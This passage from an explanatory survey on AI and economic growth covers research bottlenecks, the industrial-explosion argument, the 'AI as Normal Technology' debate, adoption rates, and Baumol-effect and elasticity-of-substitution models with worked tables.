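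Discovery can speed up even as the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas a year and can test 10 of them, so its backlog grows by 10 a year. With AI it has 40 ideas and tests 12, so the backlog grows by 28 a year even though the laboratory runs 20% more tests. If AI also helps it choose better ideas, so that one test in five succeeds instead of one in ten, its discoveries rise from 1 a year to 2.4.

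Better choices could therefore matter more than faster experiments, and drug trials provide an early test. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with a usual rate of 40–65%. But only 4 of 10 had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and this is about the usual rate. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at finding the right biological targets.

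The survey recruited scientists from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and nobody assessed the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog. Around half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which would make the backlog less valuable than its size suggests. The survey also relies on scientists' beliefs about their time, and the METR experiment showed that programmers can be badly wrong about theirs.

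Usage records suggest that AI mostly helps with the desk work of science. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The messages don't cover specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, though the scientists in Codreanu's survey used such tools about as much as coding assistants.

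Automated laboratories could ease the shortage of tests. For now they mainly handle some kinds of chemistry, the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall, and they can be prohibitively expensive. Until they improve, AI will probably speed up research most in fields where researchers can test ideas on a computer, such as mathematics and software. AI's effects through research would then favour information-heavy work at first, as the internet did, and reach materials and medicine later.

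### Robots that build robots

If AI could also replace workers in physical production, the effects would be much larger. Doubling the machines in an economy today would add little output, because there would be no spare workers to run them, and the workforce grows slowly however much the economy produces. If factories could build robots, and the chips that control them, to do this work, the economy could use its output to build more robots and factories, which would then produce still more of both.

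In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth from AI, meaning roughly 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. After considering nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, they found such growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI might expand physical production. At first AI would direct human workers, giving expert instructions to inexperienced people, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with existing physical technology the system of robots and factories might copy itself about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

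*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the robot stage would proceed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Binder used American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium, along with the machinery and buildings each industry owns. From these, Binder calculated how quickly an economy that needed no workers could reproduce everything it contains. Binder estimated that physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

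A robot-run economy would produce machinery, materials and energy, so its growth would concentrate in industries that the internet changed little. It would start small, and even if it doubled every year, a robot-run sector one thousandth the size of the rest of the economy would take ten years to match it (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time, because power stations need so much capital.

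The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **AI that can do any remote job can also run a robot.** Binder argues that remote work already includes tasks requiring spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have also done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, which suggests that robot hardware is good enough. But they did so where a person couldn't go, such as among radioactive materials, and could accept slow work. AI has also learned to write essays and proofs much sooner than it has learned to use hands.
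- **Robots are cheap for the work they do.** A $30,000 robot that replaces $30 of labour every hour, day and night, pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If it replaces only 800 hours of work a year, like the slow factory robot described earlier, it takes 15 months even with free upkeep and installation.
- **Owners reinvest nearly everything.** Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If the automated economy reinvested half its output, Binder finds that it would double every 20 months.
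- **People can fill the gaps.** If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This requires that they have the right skills and live in the right places. A former accountant can't immediately maintain a power line.

None of these assumptions requires new physics. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow the estimated growth, since they make up only a small part of total output. The first assumption matters most. The number of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, a pace that doubles it every eight years, so the process Binder describes has not begun.

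### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor put forward the main opposing view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy. In a presentation of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan says this will happen "over decades."

The essay separates four steps: researchers develop a new capability, companies build it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Each step is limited in how fast it can go, and better AI mostly helps with the first two. Progress in AI could therefore be very fast while its economic effects remain gradual. In the essay's words, "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

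They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delays. Earlier technologies have already made many information tasks quick, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints. In law and research, AI may also set off an arms race. For example, both sides in a lawsuit could write twice as many pages without the court resolving any more disputes.

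*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced the very rapid progress scenario *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, whereas the boldest users will determine how quickly AI spreads. It argues that doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to approve ChatGPT, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. It also argues that anyone can fit AI into their work, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, because AI behaves somewhat like a person.

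Narayanan and Kapoor answer that making AI available is different from changing how people work. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap between 76% and 12% is too large to be explained by the speed of adoption, so the surveys must have reached different doctors or counted different uses. Neither figure reliably shows how deeply AI has entered medicine.

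The two sides also disagree about how much practice AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand testing only as fast as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently could too. That is a fair objection to treating two decades as a fixed limit, but managers at a factory or hospital still have to see a machine work for some time before trusting it, however quickly it learned.

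Binder accepts that diffusion takes time but argues that this would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also argues that AI workers would spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars or trains, because they could adapt to workplaces not redesigned for them. If one state or country banned robots, another would probably allow them and grow much richer.

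Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI can escape the limits by improving itself, because a cleverer system would still need data from the real world and permission to act in it. They concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI designs a better one. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry presents more barriers than office work, especially where firms would have to build robots and refit factories.

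In November 2025, both groups signed a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until "strong AGI" arrives, which can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the world would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within a decade. So they mainly disagree about when it will arrive. The three signatories from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

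AI has already advanced beyond part of what the joint statement predicted. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that it would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI. Binder notes that by August 2026, AI was producing original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. In May of that year, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues described mounting evidence that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

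The economy has changed much less. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who reported average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This fits their view, but it doesn't count against the other side, which also expected gradual change at this stage. The two sides' predictions about the economy will differ only once AI can do most jobs, or if it still can't after decades.

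### The speed of adoption

Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. A fair comparison asks what share of adults had used each technology after the same time on the mass market. About 20% of American adults used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, and about 20% used the internet two years after it opened to commerce in 1995. Generative AI reached about 40% within two years and close to 53% within three, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By May 2026 it had reached 62%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

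Generative AI's lead over the personal computer is smaller at work. About a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's launch. Allen reports that 41% used generative AI on the job three years after ChatGPT's launch. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey, concluded in 2024 that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer.

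AI has spread quickly partly because it builds on earlier technologies. In the early 1980s, a new computer user had to buy a machine for thousands of dollars and learn its commands. ChatGPT was free, worked on a phone or computer that most people already owned, and responded to ordinary sentences. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* shows, with data on American households, that new technologies have generally spread faster over time, so some of AI's lead over older technologies reflects this trend.

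The share of people who have used AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. An August 2024 study cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay estimated that Americans used generative AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of their work hours. If it made them 25% more productive during those hours, it would raise productivity across the economy by 0.125% to 0.875%. People probably use AI much more intensively now, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, though direct evidence is limited. Doubling the hours would double the estimated gain, even if no one else adopted AI.

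Businesses have not clearly adopted AI faster than they adopted the internet. Nearly 89% of American workplaces with at least 100 employees had basic internet use by the end of 2000, about five years after the internet opened to commercial use. Almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The comparison is rough, because the older survey counted workplaces and any use of email, while the Census Bureau's AI survey counts firms and asks only about the past two weeks. AI has also had about a year less to spread. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that companies are adopting AI at record speed.

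Employees can start using a chatbot without asking anyone. Changing production usually takes money for equipment and agreement from managers, suppliers and sometimes regulators. That may be one reason production is still among the least common uses of AI in firms.

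## How much can the whole economy grow if the gains stay uneven?

If AI makes some industries much more productive and leaves others as they are, the slow industries will take up a growing share of work and spending, and overall growth will increasingly depend on them. How much this slows the economy depends on how easily people can replace what the slow industries make with what the fast ones make. Over the next ten years the slowdown is probably small, because most projected gains are too modest to shift spending much. But if AI took over all the work that people can do remotely, the size of the slowdown could determine whether the economy doubles or grows more than tenfold.

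### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol described the problem in 1967. The standard illustration is a string quartet, which takes four players as long to perform today as it did in Beethoven's time. Players' pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would leave for industries where output per hour has grown. Concerts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods, and the same has happened to teaching and nursing. (In 2003, after services had led the American productivity revival, Triplett and Bosworth announced that Baumol's disease had been cured.)

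Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half make software and half care for patients, and each produces one unit a year. Software workers then become ten times as productive, while care workers' productivity stays the same. Customers want exactly one unit of software with each unit of care.

If nobody changed jobs, the economy would make 500 units of software and 50 of care, and 450 units of software would be useless. So workers move from software to care until the two outputs match again. That leaves 9.1 workers in software and 90.9 in care, with each sector making 91 units instead of 50. Total output is 1.8 times what it was, and 91% of workers are now in the sector that hasn't improved.

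Growth slows as software improves. At first, software accounts for half of all spending, so a 10% rise in its productivity raises total output by about 5%. After the tenfold improvement, its share has shrunk to 9%, and a further 10% rise adds less than 1%. Even if software needed no workers, output could at most double, with all 100 people working in care.

### The elasticity of substitution

People rarely use goods in such rigid proportions. Economists measure their flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which the quantity of one good rises relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of software leads people to buy only 0.5% more of it relative to care, so software's share of spending shrinks. If σ is 1, the changes in price and quantity cancel out and software's share stays the same,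 and if σ is above 1, its share grows.

When an industry becomes far more productive, its share of the economy can shrink or grow. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, gives farming and textiles as examples. Farming shrank to 1–2% of American GDP as it became far more productive, because people wanted only so much more food. During the Industrial Revolution, large productivity gains helped make textiles a key part of Britain's economy.

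For two sectors that start at the same size, with workers free to change jobs, total output compared with the start is:

output = (½ × A^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

Here A is the fast sector's productivity relative to its starting level. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of A. The slow sector's share of workers is 1 ÷ (1 + A^(σ−1)).

| Elasticity (σ) | Output when A = 10 | Workers in the slow sector when A = 10 | Output when A = 100 | Limit as A grows without bound |
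|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8 | 91% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 76% | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 56% | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | 10 | None |
| 2 | 5.5 | 9% | 50.5 | None |

When the elasticity is below 1, A^(σ−1) shrinks towards zero as A grows, so output can never exceed 2^(1/(1−σ)). There is no ceiling at an elasticity of 1 or above. But an economy with an elasticity of 0.9 behaves almost like one with an elasticity of 1 until the fast sector has improved enormously.

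The ceiling also depends on the fast sector's size. If that sector starts with a share s of spending, total output can rise to at most (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) times its starting level. With an elasticity σ of 0.5, unlimited progress in a sector that starts with 10% of spending would raise total output by only 23%.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief show in the *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* that total output rises when workers move into the slow sector, even though the usual accounting records a loss whenever they do. With an elasticity of 0.5, the tenfold improvement raises output 2.3-fold if workers can move, but only 1.8-fold if they have to stay, because those who stayed in software would be making more of something whose price had already collapsed. Anything that stops former programmers from becoming nurses therefore makes the Baumol effect worse.

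### Projections for the next ten years

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect without an elasticity by using Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. His main inputs were that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable for about 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a TFP gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

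This estimate is low because each of the inputs is small, and slow industries have nothing to do with it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD extended the method to whole industries. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives projections for 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth over the next decade. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work.

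Each industry's gain is the product of three numbers:

gain over ten years = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × share of firms using AI

*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) used a gain of 30% per task, based on seven studies of AI at work, and took exposure from the 2023 scores described earlier. For adoption after ten years, it used either 23% of firms, roughly as with electricity, or 40%, roughly as with computers and the internet. With 40% adoption, an industry with 80% of its tasks exposed would gain 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 9.6% over the decade, and one with 30% exposed would gain 3.6%. On these assumptions, the paper estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to national TFP growth.

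In the 2026 projections, the Baumol effect is small if buyers substitute readily enough between industries' products, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries. It becomes noticeable when demand is very inflexible and neither workers nor capital can move.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a quarter of the economy becomes 10% more productive over a decade and the rest 2%. Total output rises 3.94% with an elasticity of 1, which keeps spending shares constant, and 3.92% with an elasticity of 0.5. Even with an elasticity of 0.1 and no movement between industries, it rises 3.5%. If the same quarter instead becomes ten times as productive and the rest doesn't improve, output rises 78% with an elasticity of 1 but only 45% with an elasticity of 0.5.

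For modest gains, the drag grows roughly with the square of the gap in productivity gains between industries. If AI raises productivity by 10% in finance and 2% in construction, relative prices change little, and customers have little reason to change what they buy. The Baumol effect is therefore a poor reason to expect little from AI in the next decade, but if one part of the economy made very large gains, the effect would probably keep them from carrying over in full to the whole.

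Countries with large knowledge-intensive sectors should gain more. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. The most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the American economy and about 15% of the Italian, Japanese and German ones. The economists also expect firms in Italy and Japan to adopt AI more slowly, which explains part of the difference. For comparison, they cite estimates that information technology added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States during the boom of the 1990s.

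### How gains reach industries that use little AI

Industries buy from each other, so cheaper legal or design work also lowers costs for firms that don't use AI. Filippucci and colleagues add this effect to the direct gains and subtract the Baumol effect.

Suppose a country's architects sell $30 billion of work a year, $10 billion of it to households and $20 billion to builders. The builders add $70 billion of their own work and sell $90 billion of buildings to households. GDP is $100 billion, the value of what households buy. If AI cuts the cost of architects' work by 10% and competition forces architects and builders to pass on the savings, households save $1 billion on architects and $2 billion on buildings. The total saving is 3% of GDP, and two-thirds of it comes from cheaper buildings, even though builders may not have changed how they work.

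Counting only what consumers buy directly would have missed two-thirds of the gain, which is why economists use the Domar weights described in the first section.

The builders' measured productivity would not rise in this example, because they lay as many bricks per hour as before and the saving counts toward the architects' productivity. Homebuyers could therefore benefit from AI while construction productivity stays flat.

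The same links can hold back the fast industries. A software company that runs AI agents needs electricity and chips, and if those become scarce, better software cannot fully make up for the shortage. In the OECD economists' model, each industry therefore has limited flexibility to swap one input for another.

### Weak links between tasks

A slow task can hold back output inside a single firm as well as across the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as automating more and more tasks. Automated tasks become cheap, so each takes a smaller share of spending even as their number grows. These effects can offset each other, which would keep growth steady instead of accelerating it. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase Filippucci and colleagues quote. Growth can become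 explosive only if AI automates everything, including research, as in the arguments described in the previous section.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti then tested this idea on American history. They call tasks "weak links" because, with an elasticity below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output limited. They set the elasticity at 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti estimate from data going back to 1950 that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American private business would have had almost no TFP growth through 2023, even with machines improving just as fast at the tasks they already performed.

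In their simulations of the future, automation speeds up growth very slowly at first, but the acceleration lasts at least 75 years and brings growth to 5% a year or more. Output per person is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. It makes surprisingly little difference over those 75 years whether people eventually automate every task or leave a few to humans forever.

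These results depend on a doubtful measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks each sector had automated at different dates, and they warn that their numbers are preliminary. The simulation also shows what would happen if AI automated tasks at the same pace as tractors, machine tools and spreadsheets did over seven decades, but AI might be faster.

A newer model makes the pace of automation an explicit choice. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, also use an elasticity of 0.5. They compare three scenarios for the United States in 2030:

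| Scenario | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | +1.6% |
| Substantial change | +8.3% |
| Extreme change | +32% |

In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of people's work, firms use it for 40% of that, and it cuts costs by 0.45 log points (about 36%) where they use it. Labour makes up 60% of the economy, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%. GDP rises more than TFP because firms also invest in more capital. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15% a year.

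All three scenarios have the same elasticity, so the twentyfold difference between the smallest and largest gains comes from how much work AI does and how well it does it. At least until 2030, uncertainty about AI matters much more than the exact strength of the weak links. Korinek and his co-authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers were close to the middle scenario.

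The Baumol effect is easiest to see in wages. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while electricians, builders and others whose work AI doesn't affect earn 34% more. The second group's pay rises for the same reason musicians' pay rose when factories became more productive.

### An intelligence sector and a physical sector

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do virtually, and a physical sector, which covers everything else, including skilled work such as surgery and classroom teaching. They argue that a better lesson plan helps only up to a point if a teacher still has to deliver it to a room of children.

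They set the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors at 0.6. If the sectors started with equal shares of spending and physical output stayed fixed, even unlimited intelligence could raise total output to only about 2.8 times its starting level. That ceiling would rise if workers moved into physical jobs or robots increased physical output.

In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, automating more intelligence tasks raises wages at first, because cheaper intelligence makes the whole economy more productive. Wages later fall because so many workers have moved into physical jobs that pay in those jobs drops. But if the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence work and level off some time after it is complete. The baseline holds AI capital constant during automation, which is hard to reconcile with the current investment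 boom, so rising wages may be the more realistic result.

A higher elasticity is good for output but can be bad for wages while automation is under way. If people readily accept a virtual tutor instead of a teacher in the room, AI can raise output much further, but teachers become easier to replace.

### Automating all remote work

One way to estimate how much of the economy AI could reach without robots is to measure how much work can be done remotely. In a study from the pandemic, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46% of all wages. Barnett instead used GPT-4o to classify individual tasks and found that 34% could be done remotely. Only about 13% of occupations could do all five of their most important tasks remotely, so most jobs mix remote and in-person work.

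Barnett then estimated what would happen if AI could do all the remote tasks. The number of remote workers, human and digital, rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and half of the people displaced move to work that has to be done in person. American GDP roughly doubles with an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10.

The next table applies Barnett's formula to more elasticities, assuming that remote work starts at 34% of the total and that half of the displaced workers move.

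| Elasticity | GDP after a hundredfold rise in remote work, as a multiple of today's | Limit as remote work grows without bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 53 |
| 1 | 5.6 | None |
| 2 | 17 | None |
| 10 | 31 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, almost all of the gain comes from the first hundredfold increase in remote work, and more AI beyond that adds very little. The gain also depends on the share of remote work. Using Dingel and Neiman's 46% instead of 34% would raise the first result from 1.9 to about 2.6.

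Barnett considers a tenfold expansion probable. That requires the same elasticity to hold across a hundredfold change, which nobody has observed. People make the easy substitutions first. A video call can replace a business trip, and online advice can replace some visits to a doctor, but a patient who needs an operation still needs it. The elasticity could therefore be well above 1 today and fall below 1 once remote work becomes abundant. In that case, the economy would grow quickly at first and then reach a limit that does not show up in today's data.

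### What economists know about the elasticity

None of these economists could directly measure the elasticity they needed, so each borrowed an estimate from elsewhere. The OECD model uses the elasticity between finished products, Jones and Tonetti use the one between tasks, and Barnett uses the one between remote and in-person work, so an estimate that is right for one may be wrong for another.

The low values come mostly from studies of machines and workers. Jones and Tonetti cite surveys in which the typical estimate of the capital-labour elasticity is about 0.5, and argue that the elasticity between tasks should be no higher. Kording and Marinescu take their 0.6 from estimates for American factories, reasoning that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. That analogy is loose, since much factory labour is physical. Korinek and colleagues take their 0.5 from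 a study of three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates for occupations exceed 1.

Barnett cites the pandemic as evidence for the high values. About a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall came from people who stopped working. But most of those who went home kept doing the same jobs. The episode therefore shows that many office tasks can be done remotely, but gives little evidence about whether more office work can replace building or nursing. Barnett acknowledges this reading and argues that, even if it is right, AI could still automate a lot of work.

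Barnett also uses research on the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. A review of 682 estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be closer to 4 after correcting for journals' preference for certain results. Skilled work is an imperfect stand-in for remote work, though, because surgeons are skilled but work in person, and call-centre staff can work remotely but often have no degree. Barnett takes the elasticity between food and everything else, about 0.5, as a pessimistic lower bound.

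Computers may be the most relevant evidence, because their price fell for decades, just as the price of AI is falling now. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income earned by information technology capital rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing power than in 2000 but pay a smaller share of income for it, as we would expect if the elasticity is below 1.

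Computer manufacturing suggests a milder version of this. Filippucci and colleagues report that its TFP rose about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while its share of American value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. With an elasticity of 0.5, that ninefold improvement would have cut the share to about 0.7%. The actual fall implies an elasticity of roughly 0.9, if prices fell in proportion to the productivity gains and nothing else changed. Imports and exports also affected the industry's share, so this estimate is rough.

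The wider American IT sector, which includes software, saw its share of value added rise slightly between 1988 and 2023 even as its prices fell. By itself, that would suggest an elasticity a little above 1. The difference probably reflects new products. Cheaper chips led to smartphones and online services, and spending on those replaced some of the spending lost on hardware. If AI also leads to popular new products, fast industries may keep their share of spending even if people want little more of what those industries sell today.

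Together, this evidence makes values between about 0.5 and slightly above 1 plausible for AI over the next few decades. In the table for remote work, those values correspond to anything from a doubling of GDP to a more than fivefold rise.

### The models' assumptions and the AI of late 2026

Several of these projections are based on older AI tools. The OECD economists' estimate of a 30% gain per task draws on seven studies of tools from 2020 to 2023, including early ChatGPT and the first coding assistants. Even for those tools, 30% was a cautious estimate, because some of the studies measured time saved rather than output per hour. As Filippucci and colleagues point out, finishing a task in 40% less time means doing 67% more tasks per hour. Converting all seven results to output per hour raises their average from 37% to 57%.

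Today's agents do far more than those tools. But Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose 180% while software releases rose only 30%, the same gain per task that the OECD economists assumed. That assumption is much too low for writing code and about right for finishing software, at least so far. Human review of the code limits how much more software gets released.

Adoption also appears to be ahead of the more cautious scenario, which had 23% of American firms using AI after ten years. About a quarter already do. However, the OECD economists meant regular use in a firm's core business, while the Census Bureau now counts any use in any function. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said in August 2026 that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. That is closer to the kind of use the projections depend on, but the figure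 doesn't show how much of those workers' time is involved.

Productivity growth has already risen by more than most of the ten-year projections. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts American labour productivity growth at about 1.3% a year in 2013–19 and 2.4% since 2022. If AI had caused the whole 1.1-point increase, its effect would have reached the upper end of the OECD economists' projections in under four years. But part of the rise came too early for AI to have caused it, so we can't use the rise to tell which model is right.

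AI's progress in research is harder to fit into these models. Korinek and colleagues find that even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take years to accumulate. They think this is probably a lower bound because the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. AI can already prove difficult theorems by itself, but the backlog of untested hypotheses described in the previous section is consistent with the model's assumption that physical work holds research back.

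Most of the models also leave out robots. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci and colleagues added a scenario in which AI combines with robotics and extends to manual work, and the national gain was larger than in their main scenarios. Driverless taxis show that AI can do at least one common physical job. Each physical job that machines learn to do removes a weak link, which raises both output and the limit on how far it can grow.
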